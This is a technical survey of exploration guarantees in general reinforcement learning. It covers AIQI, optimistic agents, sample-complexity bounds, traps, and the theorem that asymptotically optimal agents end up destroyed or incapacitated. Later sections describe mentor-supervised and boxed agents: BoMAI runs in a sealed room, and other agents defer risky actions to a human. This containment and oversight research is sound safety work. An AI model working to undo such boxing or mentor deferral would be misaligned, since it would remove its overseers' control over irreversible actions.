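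On the smaller grid, the three agents performed about equally well. On the larger one, Inq and BayesExp performed similarly, and both did better than Thompson sampling. When the Thompson agent picks an environment where the dispenser is more than six steps away, its planner finds no reward within reach and it moves at random. For Inq and BayesExp, visiting a new cell nearby is always worthwhile because it provides information.

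The short planning limit probably explains most of this difference. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon for ε = 0.01 is 459 steps, but a six-move plan can reach at most 85 of the 400 cells on the larger grid. An agent that could plan across the whole grid would walk straight to the cell where its chosen environment put the dispenser. The comparison therefore shows that seeking information helps an agent with a short planning range, but it doesn't test the difference between strong optimality and optimality in mean. The task also has no long sequence of actions that sacrifice reward for an expedition to discover. Cohen and colleagues point out that exploring a grid world well only requires visiting new cells.

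### AIQI

All the agents above use a model of the environment to choose actions. AIQI, the agent from *A Model-Free Universal AI*, instead predicts its own return, which is the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. At each step, it picks a random action with a fixed probability τ and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted return.

A return becomes known only after H steps, so AIQI uses N separate predictors, where N is at least H, and each handles every N-th step. By the time a predictor is used again, the return from its previous step is known. Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture over rules that assign probabilities to returns, rather than over environments.

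AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, which means that with probability one, its gap eventually stays below any number larger than ε. The designer chooses ε in advance and sets the other parameters to match. For γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires 226 predictors, returns over 149 steps, at least 2,000 levels, and a random action on at most one step in 2,000. The gap need not go to zero, because the random actions never stop. When ε is below 1/4, AIQI needs this randomness, because Lattimore and Hutter's counterexample rules out the guarantee for any deterministic policy.

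The proof first uses merging to show that the predicted returns become accurate along AIQI's own history. AIQI takes every action with probability at least τ divided by the number of actions, so the predictions must also become accurate for short sequences of actions that it would not normally choose. Once they are accurate, AIQI's action is close to the best one, given how it will behave afterwards.

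This does not make the whole policy optimal, because AIQI might act badly later. But the gap to the optimum at one step is at most the loss from the current action plus γ times the expected gap at the next step, if the agent takes the action whose value AIQI underestimates most. Applying this bound L times leaves L small losses and a remainder of at most γ^L. With γ = 0.95 and L = 78, the remainder is below 0.02.

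However, AIQI would extremely rarely take any particular sequence of 78 actions. With two actions and the parameters above, the proof requires the predicted and true distributions along AIQI's history to agree to within about 10^−281. AIQI may do well much sooner, but the theorem does not imply that it will.

The theorem also requires a "grain of truth", meaning that each of AIQI's predictors must give positive weight to the rule that correctly predicts AIQI's own returns in the true environment. AIXI's mixture only has to include the true environment, whose description does not depend on AIXI. AIQI's returns also depend on its later actions, which depend on its predictors, so the class of rules they mix over must contain a correct description of the behavior that the class itself produces. The class of all computable rules does not obviously qualify, because a mixture over all of them is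 not computable, and AIQI's returns may then follow no computable rule.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* avoids this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. If the classes contain every rule that a program with this oracle can estimate, and such a program can also estimate the environment, then AIQI's returns follow a rule in the classes. This requires AIQI to break ties at random.

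The theorem extends from geometric discounting to discounts that fall at least as fast as a geometric sequence. Under the same conditions, if several AIQI agents interact and each has a grain of truth about the environment that the others create for it, then with probability one their policies eventually form an approximate Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone.

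### Which of these agents a program could run

No program can run any of these agents over all computable environments, even with access to random numbers, because every program fails in some computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter's agent can be computed with only a source of random numbers for a smaller class if a program can list the environments in the class and compute each of them. One such class is the deterministic Markov decision processes with finitely many states and rational rewards. Inq is computable for any finite class of computable environments.

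For the full class, one can ask for the weaker property of limit computability. An agent is limit computable if a program can keep revising its answer about the next action until the answer is right, even if it never signals that the answer is final. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI is not limit computable in general, because no such program can always determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. Accepting any action whose value is within ε of the best removes this problem. BayesExp has the same problem because it relies on exactly optimal policies, but Leike and Hutter construct a variant that is limit computable and weakly optimal.

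| Agent | Guarantee | Environment class | Discounting | Randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Weak | All deterministic computable environments | Geometric | Random bursts, replaceable by fixed random sequences |
| BayesExp | Weak | All computable stochastic environments | Horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age | None |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | Any countable class that contains μ | Any summable discount | Picks an environment once per horizon |
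| Inq | Strong | All computable stochastic environments | Bounded horizon | Decides at every step whether to explore |
| AIQI | Strong, to within ε | Environments for which its predictors have a grain of truth | Geometric or faster | Random action with fixed probability |

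## How many bad actions an agent must take

Most guarantees for exploring agents don't include a convergence rate, so they allow any number of bad actions before the agent does well. The number of large prediction errors, by contrast, has a bound proportional to K(μ). Bad actions are harder to bound because a failed action may rule out only one of many hypotheses.

### A 20-bit password

A safe with a 20-bit password poses the same problem as the million buttons. There are N = 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible passwords, and entering one takes one action. The right one gives a reward of 1 each time the agent enters it, and all others give 0. If all passwords are equally likely and the agent never repeats a failed one, it makes about 524,000 wrong tries on average. No agent can do better, because k tries cover at most k passwords. After 10,000 tries, the chance that the agent has opened the safe is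 below 1%.

The mixture predicts well throughout the search. When m passwords remain, it gives the next try a success probability of 1/m. A failed try therefore produces an error above 0.1 only when fewer than ten passwords remain, and at most eight predictions in the search are off by more than 0.1. The total log loss is again ln N, or about 13.9. Each extra bit in the password adds 0.69 to the log loss but doubles the number of wrong tries.

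| Password length | Number of passwords N | Total log loss, ln N | Average wrong tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 6.9 | 512 |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 13.9 | 524,000 |
| 30 bits | 1.07 billion | 20.8 | 537 million |
| 40 bits | 1.10 trillion | 27.7 | 550 billion |

The agent needs 20 bits of information, and its first try has an expected information gain of about 0.00002 bits. If the safe also showed whether the number entered was too high or too low, the agent could halve the remaining range with each try and would fail at most 20 times.

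These averages assume that the agent keeps searching. At γ = 0.95, searching has an expected value of 20/N, or about 0.00002. If another action gives a reward of 0.0001 at every step, the Bayes-optimal agent takes that action forever and never enters a password. It falls short of the optimum by almost 1 at every step, so it takes infinitely many bad actions.

### Hutter's exponential bound

Hutter's first report on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gives an upper bound on the number of errors AIXI makes when it is rewarded for predicting a sequence. Every error lowers the mixture's probability for the history by at least a fixed amount α. This probability starts at 1 and cannot become negative, so AIXI makes at most 1/α errors.

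The source of α is easy to see if the agent cares only about its next reward. Suppose μ is deterministic, rewards are 0 or 1, and some action always earns a 1. The mixture assigns probability at least w_μ to the history followed by a reward for that action. The agent picks an action for which this probability is at least as high. If no reward follows, the mixture loses all of that probability, which is at least w_μ out of a total of at most 1. The agent therefore makes at most 1/w_μ errors, which is 2^K(μ) with the usual prior.

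In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter calls this the best possible bound that depends on K(μ) alone. He also calls it vacuous, because the steps of practical interest come long before step 2^K(μ). If K(μ) is 100 bits, the bound allows about 10^30 errors. He concludes that useful bounds must depend on other properties of the environment.

Hutter considers a property called "uniformity". In a uniform environment, the mixture's error about an action the agent does not take is at most a constant c times its error about the action the agent takes. Good predictions about the agent's own actions then imply good predictions about the alternatives. With a bounded horizon, the agent's rate of wrong decisions, weighted by their severity, goes to zero. Uniformity is a demanding condition. In the password problem, when the agent first enters a wrong password, the mixture is off by 1/N for that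 password and by almost 1 for the right one, so c would have to be about a million. Hutter acknowledges that some relevant environments are not uniform.

### Optimistic agents

An agent can keep searching without a separate exploration rule if it acts on the best case instead of the average. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, introduced such an agent for any finite class of deterministic environments. It works as follows:

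- Among the environments that fit the history, the agent picks the one with the highest optimal value.
- It follows the optimal policy for that environment.
- If a percept contradicts the environment, the agent drops it and picks again from those that still fit.

The optimistic agent does not use prior weights. In the two-button problem, it presses B at once because, in the best case, B gives a reward of 1. If B gives nothing, the agent returns to A and has lost one step. In the password problem, it keeps entering passwords until the safe opens, even if another action gives a reward of 0.0001 per step. Unlike the Bayes-optimal agent, it never underestimates the best value available.

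Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with N environments and geometric discounting, the agent's value is more than ε below the optimum on at most

(N − 1) · ln ε / ln γ

steps. The second factor is the effective horizon for ε, here called ℓ.

Let ν be the environment the agent is currently using, and suppose ν correctly predicts the next ℓ percepts. During those steps the agent gets the same rewards it would get in ν. Later rewards carry at most ε of the discount weight, so the agent's true value is at most ε below the optimal value in ν. The true environment μ also fits the history, and the agent chose ν over it, so the optimal value in ν is at least as high as in μ. The agent's true value is therefore at most ε below the optimal value in μ.

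A larger gap can occur only during the ℓ steps before a contradiction. Each contradiction eliminates at least one environment, and none eliminates μ, so there are at most N − 1 contradictions and at most ℓ(N − 1) steps with a larger gap.

The proof also requires ν to remain the most favorable environment until a percept contradicts it, which geometric discounting guarantees. If another environment later offered a better plan, following the current plan until then and switching would have been better from the start, so the agent would not have chosen ν.

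For N = 2^20, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the horizon is 90 steps and the bound is about 94 million. In the password problem, the agent makes at most N − 1 wrong guesses, because each one is a contradiction and the 90-step periods overlap. After the last contradiction, the agent acts optimally forever. It may still be using a false environment, but that environment gives it at least as much reward as it could get by knowing μ.

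### Optimism with uncertain outcomes

The history may never strictly contradict a stochastic environment, so Sunehag and Hutter use a threshold z between 0 and 1. The agent drops an environment once the probability that environment gives the history falls below z times the highest probability any environment in the class gives it. The agent also chooses the most favorable environment again at every step, because another environment may become more favorable even without a contradiction.

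The probability that a given false environment ever assigns the history at least 1/z times the probability that the true environment μ assigns it is at most z. The agent therefore keeps μ forever with probability at least 1 − z(N − 1), which is about 99% for N = 1,000 and z = 0.00001. In that case, all remaining environments merge with μ along the agent's history, and the agent's gap eventually stays below any given ε. The theorem does not limit the number of bad steps because merging has no guaranteed rate.

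AIXI also succeeds if its mixture is optimistic enough. Sunehag and Hutter prove that AIXI's value converges to the optimum if, from some step on, the optimal value under the mixture ξ is at least the optimal value under the true environment μ. Dominance alone does not guarantee this condition, which fails in Orseau's counterexample. Adding one very favorable hypothesis to the mixture can help. In Sunehag and Hutter's example, the agent must pass through four states with negative rewards to find out whether a sixth state is good or bad. A Bayesian agent may never go without a strong reason to expect a good outcome. If the mixture includes an environment where the sixth state gives a very high reward, the agent goes.

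Sunehag and Hutter also suggest choosing several universal machines instead of one, and acting at each step on whichever machine's mixture has the highest optimal value. Only one of the mixtures then has to be optimistic at any step. They say this eases the problem of choosing a machine but does not fully resolve it.

### Sample complexity

For stochastic environments, the usual measure of bad steps is sample complexity. An agent has sample complexity Λ for a class if, in every environment of the class, its gap exceeds ε on at most Λ steps with probability at least 1 − δ. In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) bound the sample complexity of their algorithm, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), for any finite class.

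At each step, MERL considers every policy that is optimal in at least one remaining environment, and finds the policy whose value differs most between two remaining environments. If the difference is more than ε/4, MERL follows that policy for about one effective horizon and compares the reward it receives with both environments' predictions. Otherwise, it takes the optimal action for the first remaining environment on its list. This is safe because each of these policies then has nearly the same value in all the remaining environments, including μ.

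Rewards vary by chance, so one comparison is weak evidence. MERL keeps a running sum for each environment. After each test, it adds the prediction minus the reward to the sum of the environment that predicted more, and the reward minus the prediction to the sum of the one that predicted less. For the true environment μ these differences average zero, so after E tests their sum is typically of order √E. If a false environment's predictions are off by ε on every test, its sum grows like εE, which clearly exceeds √E after a little more than 1/ε² tests. MERL drops an environment when its sum exceeds a threshold that grows slightly faster than √E.

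The proof is harder than this suggests, because the agent doesn't know which of the two predictions is wrong. The true value lies between them, so one is off by at least half the difference between them. But the other may be exactly right, so a false environment can be tested many times without yielding any evidence against it.

With values between 0 and 1, MERL's sample complexity is at most of order

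N / (ε²(1 − γ)) · log²(N/(δε)),

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. There are N environments to test, each needs about 1/ε² tests, and each test takes about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The constants are enormous. For two environments with γ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the explicit bound in Lattimore and colleagues' theorem allows several trillion bad steps.

The lower bound shows that the linear dependence on N is unavoidable in general. In one state, the agent chooses among N actions, and in the k-th environment action k is slightly better than the others. The agent has to try each action about 1/ε² times to detect this advantage, so any algorithm has a sample complexity of at least order N/(ε²(1 − γ)) · log(1/δ). The password problem is similar but has no noise, so one try per password is enough.

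Sunehag and Hutter criticize MERL for exploring the most uncertain option, even when it is worth at most 0.3 and another is certain to give 0.9. MERL's pseudocode avoids this mistake because the worse option is not optimal in any remaining environment. But suppose one option is worth between 0 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.95. MERL tests the first because its range is wider, while an optimistic agent chooses the second.

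They therefore combine MERL's elimination test with optimistic choice. For an agent that maximizes only the next reward, they prove a bound of order N/ε², up to logarithmic factors. They conjecture that the combined agent also matches MERL's bound for other values of γ.

### Infinite classes

The bound for finite classes extends to an infinite class if every environment in it is close to one of finitely many environments. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value over all policies and histories. If N balls of radius ε cover the class, a variant of MERL has the same bound for gaps above 2ε, with N in place of the number of environments. A compact class has such a finite cover for every ε.

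The class of all computable environments is not compact, and no agent has a uniform bound for it. For any deterministic policy with two actions and any n, some environment rewards only the opposite of the policy's action at each of the first n steps. A program for this environment only needs to store n actions, so the environment is computable even if the policy is not. The agent earns nothing for n steps when it could have earned 1 at each, so its gap is large until shortly before step n. Since n can be any number, no finite bound covers all these environments. Randomizing doesn't help, because any policy is wrong half the time on average against a randomly chosen list of n actions.

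With a bounded horizon, Inq's gap still goes to zero with probability one in any computable environment, so it exceeds ε at only finitely many steps. But the number of these steps has no upper limit across the class. A uniform bound would be possible if the environment's complexity were known to be at most k bits. At most 2^k environments meet that limit, so MERL could use N = 2^k, but its bound would again be exponential in k.

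Sunehag and Hutter describe an optimistic agent for infinite classes of deterministic environments that starts with a few environments and adds others from a fixed list. It adds one only when both the number of environments added so far and the number of steps at which its environments have predicted different results for the chosen action are below a budget that grows over time. If only the next reward matters, the number of errors by any step is at most the budget plus a constant C, the number of steps before the agent adds the true environment μ. A budget of √t allows at most 1,000 + C errors in the first million steps. A budget that grows more slowly reduces later errors but increases C, and the agent cannot calculate C because it does not know where μ is on the list.

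### Structure that brings the count down

The lower bound applies to the worst classes of N environments, where the agent has to test each environment almost separately. In other classes, one observation can rule out many environments. Lattimore and colleagues note that their bound is very weak for Markov decision processes, because the number of balls needed to cover the class grows exponentially with the number of states. The best known algorithms depend at most quadratically on the number of states, since learning about the transitions from one state rules out a large part of the class.

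Sunehag and Hutter generalize this idea to environments built from "laws". A law predicts some features of the next observation and makes no prediction about the rest. Its predictions may depend on the history and the action. A set of laws defines an environment if together they predict every feature and never contradict each other. When an observation contradicts a law, the agent can drop every environment that contains that law.

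For example, suppose each observation consists of the same 20 binary features, whose values never change. Forty laws, two for each feature, are enough to describe all 2^20 possible environments. Each environment needs 20 of these laws, so at most 20 can be false. The error bound for the optimistic agent therefore falls from (N − 1)ℓ to 20ℓ, or from about 94 million bad steps to 1,800 at γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01.

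The saving depends on what the agent can observe. A combination lock that opens after the right sequence of 20 binary actions has as many possible codes as the safe. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) uses such locks to construct problems where the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the code's length. In these problems, even letting the learner restart from other states does not help.

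*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) compares two ways to represent such a lock. The number of states grows exponentially with the length of the code if every sequence of actions counts as a separate state, but only linearly if the state records how far the lock has advanced. An agent that sees after each action whether the lock has advanced can find the code one action at a time, with at most 20 wrong actions for a 20-bit code.

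Some general bounds contain log N instead of N. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites one equal to a "decision-estimation coefficient" times the logarithm of the number of models. The coefficient measures how much reward the agent has to give up for the information it gains, and it is small if ordinary actions reveal a lot about which action is best. For the password problem it must be very large, because no agent can avoid half a million failures on average. The logarithm can also be too large to be useful. In the thesis's setting, where the learner has a set of policies but no model of the environment, this logarithm grows in proportion to the number of possible observations.

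## Traps, and what optimality in the limit is worth

An agent that enters a wrong password loses one step, but some mistakes are permanent. A trap is a low-reward situation that the agent cannot escape, whatever it does later. An agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as asymptotically optimal, because the guarantees compare its value only with the best value available from inside the trap.

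### One irreversible action

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an environment with two states. In the first, action *a* gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent there, while action *b* moves it to the second state, where it gets a reward of 0 whatever it does. Suppose instead that *a* gives 0.8, so the agent cannot rule out something better. An agent with γ = 0.95 takes *a* for 99 steps and then takes *b* at step 100, which gives no reward.

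| Step | Best value available | Agent's value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.795 | 0.005 |
| 90 | 0.8 | 0.321 | 0.479 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 101 and later | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is exactly zero from step 101 on, so the agent meets the strong, weak and in-mean criteria in this environment. Its gap averages about 0.000016 over the first million steps. In those steps it earns a total reward of 79.2, while an agent that always takes action *a* earns 800,000.

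The definition allows an agent to fall into the trap because, as in the heaven-and-hell example, no algorithm can avoid it both in this environment and in one with the two actions swapped. But an agent can also satisfy the definition after falling into a trap it could have avoided.

### Why exploring everything ends in destruction

An agent that never takes b might be missing something, since b could lead to a reward of 1 forever if taken after step 5,000. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes how one author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing out on something huge. An agent that is guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment has to try such actions.

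Their theorem concerns events, which are sets of infinite histories. An event is accessible infinitely often if some type of situation keeps recurring and the agent could follow a plan for k steps from there that would make the event happen with probability at least some fixed ε > 0. A program must be able to recognise the situation and compute the plan. If no such situation and plan exist, the event has become inaccessible.

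Suppose the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and its value in the true environment does not approach 1. Cohen and colleagues call this second condition the No Heaven Assumption. Then, with probability one, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in their terminology, incapacitated.

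The paper deliberately leaves "destruction" undefined. The theorem holds whether the word means that all later rewards are 0 or that percepts no longer depend on actions. The paper uses "incapacitated" because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself. It gives the example of mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives people the capacity to do so. It concedes that "incapacitated" does not suit a chess program.

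Leike observed that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore for a whole effective horizon infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues later proved that if a recognisable situation keeps recurring, such an agent will carry out every computable plan of every finite length from that situation infinitely often.

Suppose the agent carried out some plan only n − 1 times. Let ν be an environment that copies the true one until the agent completes the plan an nth time, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable. The agent never sees it differ from the true one, so by the No Heaven Assumption the agent's value stays below 1 by some margin. But whenever the agent is one step short of completing the plan an nth time, the optimal value in ν is 1. If such moments recur forever, the gap in ν does not go to zero, which contradicts strong optimality.

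It remains to show that the agent is one step short of completing the plan infinitely often. This follows by induction on the length of the plan. For a plan of one step, every recurrence of the situation is such a moment. For a plan of m steps, we can assume the result for plans of m − 1 steps. The agent then completes the first m − 1 steps infinitely often, and each time it has one step left.

If each attempt at a dangerous plan destroys the agent with probability at least 0.01, the survival probabilities multiply, so the agent survives 1,000 separate attempts with probability at most about 0.00004, and infinitely many with probability zero. In the two-state environment, action b is available at every step until the agent takes it, so a strongly optimal agent falls into the trap with probability one.

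A slightly weaker version of the theorem applies to a weakly optimal agent, and it requires the recurring situation to occupy a positive fraction of all steps. Such an agent may neglect plans that become available less and less often.

### Where the theorem does not apply

If action a gave a reward of 1, as in Kosoy's original example, an agent could take it forever without losing any reward. A designer could arrange this by giving the agent nearly the maximum reward from some point on, but Cohen and colleagues remark that this essentially freezes the agent's policy. They also say that the exception doesn't help BayesExp, Thompson sampling or Inq, because these agents keep trying everything even where a heaven is available.

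The theorem also assumes that the agent has a guarantee in every computable environment. An agent that can rule out in advance every environment where b leads to great rewards need not try b. Its guarantee then covers only the remaining environments, and its designer must justify leaving out the others.

The danger must also recur with a probability that stays above some fixed positive number. Suppose the nth opportunity to take a risk is fatal with probability 1/n², starting from n = 2. The agent then survives all of them with probability 1/2. Destruction has become inaccessible under the definitions, even though the agent may have lost no ability and the world has just become safer. "Destroyed or incapacitated" overstates the theorem's result in such cases. The theorem also gives no time limit for either outcome, so an agent might do useful work for a very long time first.

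### Recoverability and regret

Leike and colleagues instead assume that the environment is recoverable, meaning that it has no traps of lasting importance. Their definition compares an agent that follows the worst possible policy until step t with one that follows the optimal policy from the start. The environment is recoverable if the difference between the values they can expect by acting optimally from step t on goes to zero as t grows. In the two-state environment the difference stays at 0.8, so the assumption fails.

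Under this assumption, an agent's performance in the limit also bounds its regret. The regret over m steps is the highest expected total reward that any policy could achieve in those steps, minus the agent's expected total. Rewards are not discounted and the comparison starts at step 1, so regret includes all the reward lost to a trap. The agent that took b at step 100 has a regret of about 799,900 after a million steps. Regret is sublinear if regret divided by m goes to zero as m grows.

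Leike and colleagues prove that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment, provided that the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. In a recoverable environment, the agent's past mistakes eventually stop mattering, so its expected discounted reward from step t on comes close to that of any policy followed from step 1.

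A lemma then turns discounted differences into a total. If the discounted difference stays below ε from step t₀ on, the total difference over m steps is at most

t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H(1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

where H is the effective horizon at step m. One discount that fits is γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t, whose horizon for ε = 0.01 is about 9,230 steps at step one million. If t₀ is 10,000, the regret after a million steps is at most about 29,300. The theorem gives no way to calculate t₀, so it still sets no date by which the agent does well.

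If the agent's horizon grows, an environment with finitely many hidden states is recoverable as long as the agent can, roughly speaking, always get from any state to any other. Suppose the worst mistake forces a detour of 100 steps without reward. Under the discount above, those steps carry about 5% of the remaining weight at step one million and 0.5% at step 100 million, so the loss shrinks toward zero. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.95, they carry 99.4% of the remaining weight at every step, and the same environment is not recoverable.

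Thompson sampling works with growing horizons, so its regret is sublinear in all these environments. But Inq's guarantee requires a bounded horizon, so the regret theorem applies to it only in environments where recovery is nearly immediate, such as bandits.

Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment perfectly can have linear regret. Suppose one choice gives a reward of 1 for 100 steps and then 0 forever, and the other gives 0.9 forever. At γ = 0.95 the first has a normalized discounted value of 0.994 and the second 0.9, so the optimal discounted policy enters the trap, and after step 100 it gets 0.9 less reward per step than the other choice would have given.

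### Matching a mentor

If an agent cannot safely discover which actions are traps, it could let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues pair their negative theorem with an agent called Mentee, which takes the Bayes-optimal action except when it asks a mentor to choose. It asks more often when it expects to learn more about either the environment or the mentor. The mentor need not be an expert, but the mentor's policy must belong to a countable class in which Mentee gives every policy positive prior weight. If the horizon is bounded, the probability of asking goes to zero, and for any ε > 0, Mentee's value is eventually never more than ε below the mentor's.

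Mentee was tested on 10 × 10 grids where each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps. Because its mentor already knew where the traps were, the comparison shows the value of that knowledge more than the merit of a particular exploration rule.

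*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) introduces BoMAI, an agent that applies the same idea to episodes of fixed length. The name stands for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, because the agent runs in a sealed room and maximizes reward only within the current episode. A human mentor controls some whole episodes, and in the others BoMAI acts optimally according to its single most probable model. The paper assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy both have positive prior weight, and that the priors have finite entropy.

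BoMAI hands an episode over to its mentor with a probability p proportional to the expected information gain. As with Inq, the total information to gain is finite, which here makes the expected sum of p² over all episodes finite. The mentor episodes could still go on forever, as they would if p were 1/i in episode i. In the limit, BoMAI's expected reward per episode is at least the mentor's.

Both guarantees share a weakness with asymptotic optimality, because they compare the agent with what the mentor could do from the agent's current position. If Mentee enters a trap while acting on its own, the guarantee still holds because the mentor could do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Wrong beliefs about an action Mentee has never seen could still lead it into a trap.

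### Pessimism about untried actions

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this remaining danger. Their agent selects environments in descending order of current weight until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across the selected environments.

To decide whether to ask its mentor, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs. It asks the mentor if the modeled mentor's value in that environment exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is 0.

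In the two-button case, where B gives reward with prior weight 0.3, an agent with β = 0.95 considers both environments and presses A, for a worst-case value of 0.5. Suppose the agent is sure that its mentor always presses B, and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2. With probability 0.3, the agent draws the environment where B gives reward, and there is then a 0.25 probability that the margin is small enough for it to ask. So it has a 7.5% chance of asking at each step, and first asks after about 13 steps on average. If B does give reward, the agent presses B on its own from then on.

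Cohen and Hutter assume the same about the mentor as for Mentee, and also that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some positive number. The agent again comes to match or exceed the mentor while asking ever less often. Unlike Mentee, it also has a guarantee about its whole life. Take any event E that has not yet happened and that a program can recognise within suitable limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

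(1 − β) / (c_E · w_μ).

Here c_E is the prior weight of an environment that copies μ until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever, divided by the prior weight of μ. The two environments make identical predictions until E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed until then. If β is high enough, the agent always considers the punishing copy when it plans. Causing E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks. The same kind of hypothesis that protects against disaster here made AIXI obey an arbitrary policy under the dogmatic prior.

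Nobody has to define the disaster or even think of it in advance, but a given β protects only against events that are simple enough. If describing E takes ten extra bits, c_E is about 1/1,000. Keeping the risk below 1% then requires 1 − β to be about 10^−7 if w_μ = 0.01, and about 10^−11 if w_μ = 2^−20. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor choose the actions for a while to raise the weight of μ.

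The agent is also cautious about good events. It would be as reluctant to use a better tool for the first time as to start a fire, unless the mentor had done so before. It can still do better than its mentor by choosing more wisely among familiar actions. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to pick heads or tails, and heads gives twice the reward of tails. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time, however high β is.

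### Delegating the risky actions

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning requires more of the mentor, whom she calls the advisor, and guarantees more. The agent has a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing a Markov decision process with finitely many states and the advisor's policy. The advisor must never take an action that lowers the best achievable long-run value, and in every state it must take a long-run optimal action with probability above some ε. Kosoy calls such an advisor ε-sane.

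The agent chooses which hypothesis to act on much as in Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether, under every hypothesis it has not yet discarded, the advisor might take that action in this state. If not, it delegates the choice to the advisor. In the two-state environment and the version with a and b swapped, the advisor would never take b in one or a in the other, so the agent delegates its first action. The advisor's choice reveals which environment the agent is in, and the agent needs no further help.

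Kosoy bounds a discounted form of regret that compares the agent with the best policy from the very start, so an agent that enters a trap does not automatically meet the bound. The bound is proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4) with high probability. When 1 − γ falls from 10^−4 to 10^−8, the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, while the regret bound falls tenfold and the number of delegations rises tenfold.

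For ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and a moderate loss from ordinary mistakes, the other factors multiply to about 132, apart from an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, the bound is informative only when 1 − γ is below about 3 × 10^−9. The designer must also tune the algorithm to a particular γ. Kosoy's analysis does not extend to infinite classes, so it gives no guarantee for the class of all computable environments.

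| Agent | Assumption about the mentor | Environments | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Policy has positive prior weight | All computable, bounded horizon | Matches the mentor from its current position; asks ever less often |
| BoMAI | Policy has positive prior weight | Countable class, fixed-length episodes | The same, for reward within an episode |
| Pessimistic agent | Policy has positive prior weight | Countable class, rewards above a positive minimum | The same, and rarely causes an unprecedented event alone |
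| Delegative agent | Never enters a trap; has a fixed minimum chance of the best action | Finite list of finite Markov decision processes | Low regret from the start, with few delegations |

### The case for Bayes-optimality

The destruction theorem can also be used to defend the agent that explores too little. In the online discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Wei Dai noted that the paper calls it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is too great. He asked why the paper did not conclude that Bayes-optimality is preferable to asymptotic optimality.

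A Bayes-optimal agent weighs the danger of a trap against the possible gain. Suppose it can safely earn 0.8 per step, or pull an unknown lever that gives a reward of 1 per step forever with probability 0.9 and is otherwise a trap that gives 0 forever. The expected reward from pulling the lever is 0.9 per step, so the agent pulls it. If the probability of a trap were above 0.2, the agent would never pull it.

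Now suppose the agent can first inspect the lever, which takes one step and earns no reward. At γ = 0.95 and a trap probability of 0.1, inspecting and then choosing is worth 0.95 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 0.931. The agent therefore inspects before doing anything irreversible, without needing a separate safety rule.

The agent eventually stops testing for the same reason. Cohen and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9 in which action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, and action 1 gives 0 until an unknown step and 1 after that. With probability 1/2, that step never comes. Testing action 1 at the start has a value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never testing. After a failed test at step 100, the probability that action 1 will ever give a reward is only 1/103, and another test has a value of at most 0.455. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep testing anyway.

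Exploring to meet an optimality guarantee can reduce reward even without traps. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which one known arm gives a reward of 1 − ε, and one of n other arms gives 1 while the rest give 0. For n = 100 and ε = 0.01, the Bayes-optimal agent keeps the known arm and loses 1 unit of reward over 100 steps. They estimate that Thompson sampling loses about 50 units looking for an improvement of 0.01 per step. They also warn that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and even requires it to explore them all in case they contain "hidden treasure".

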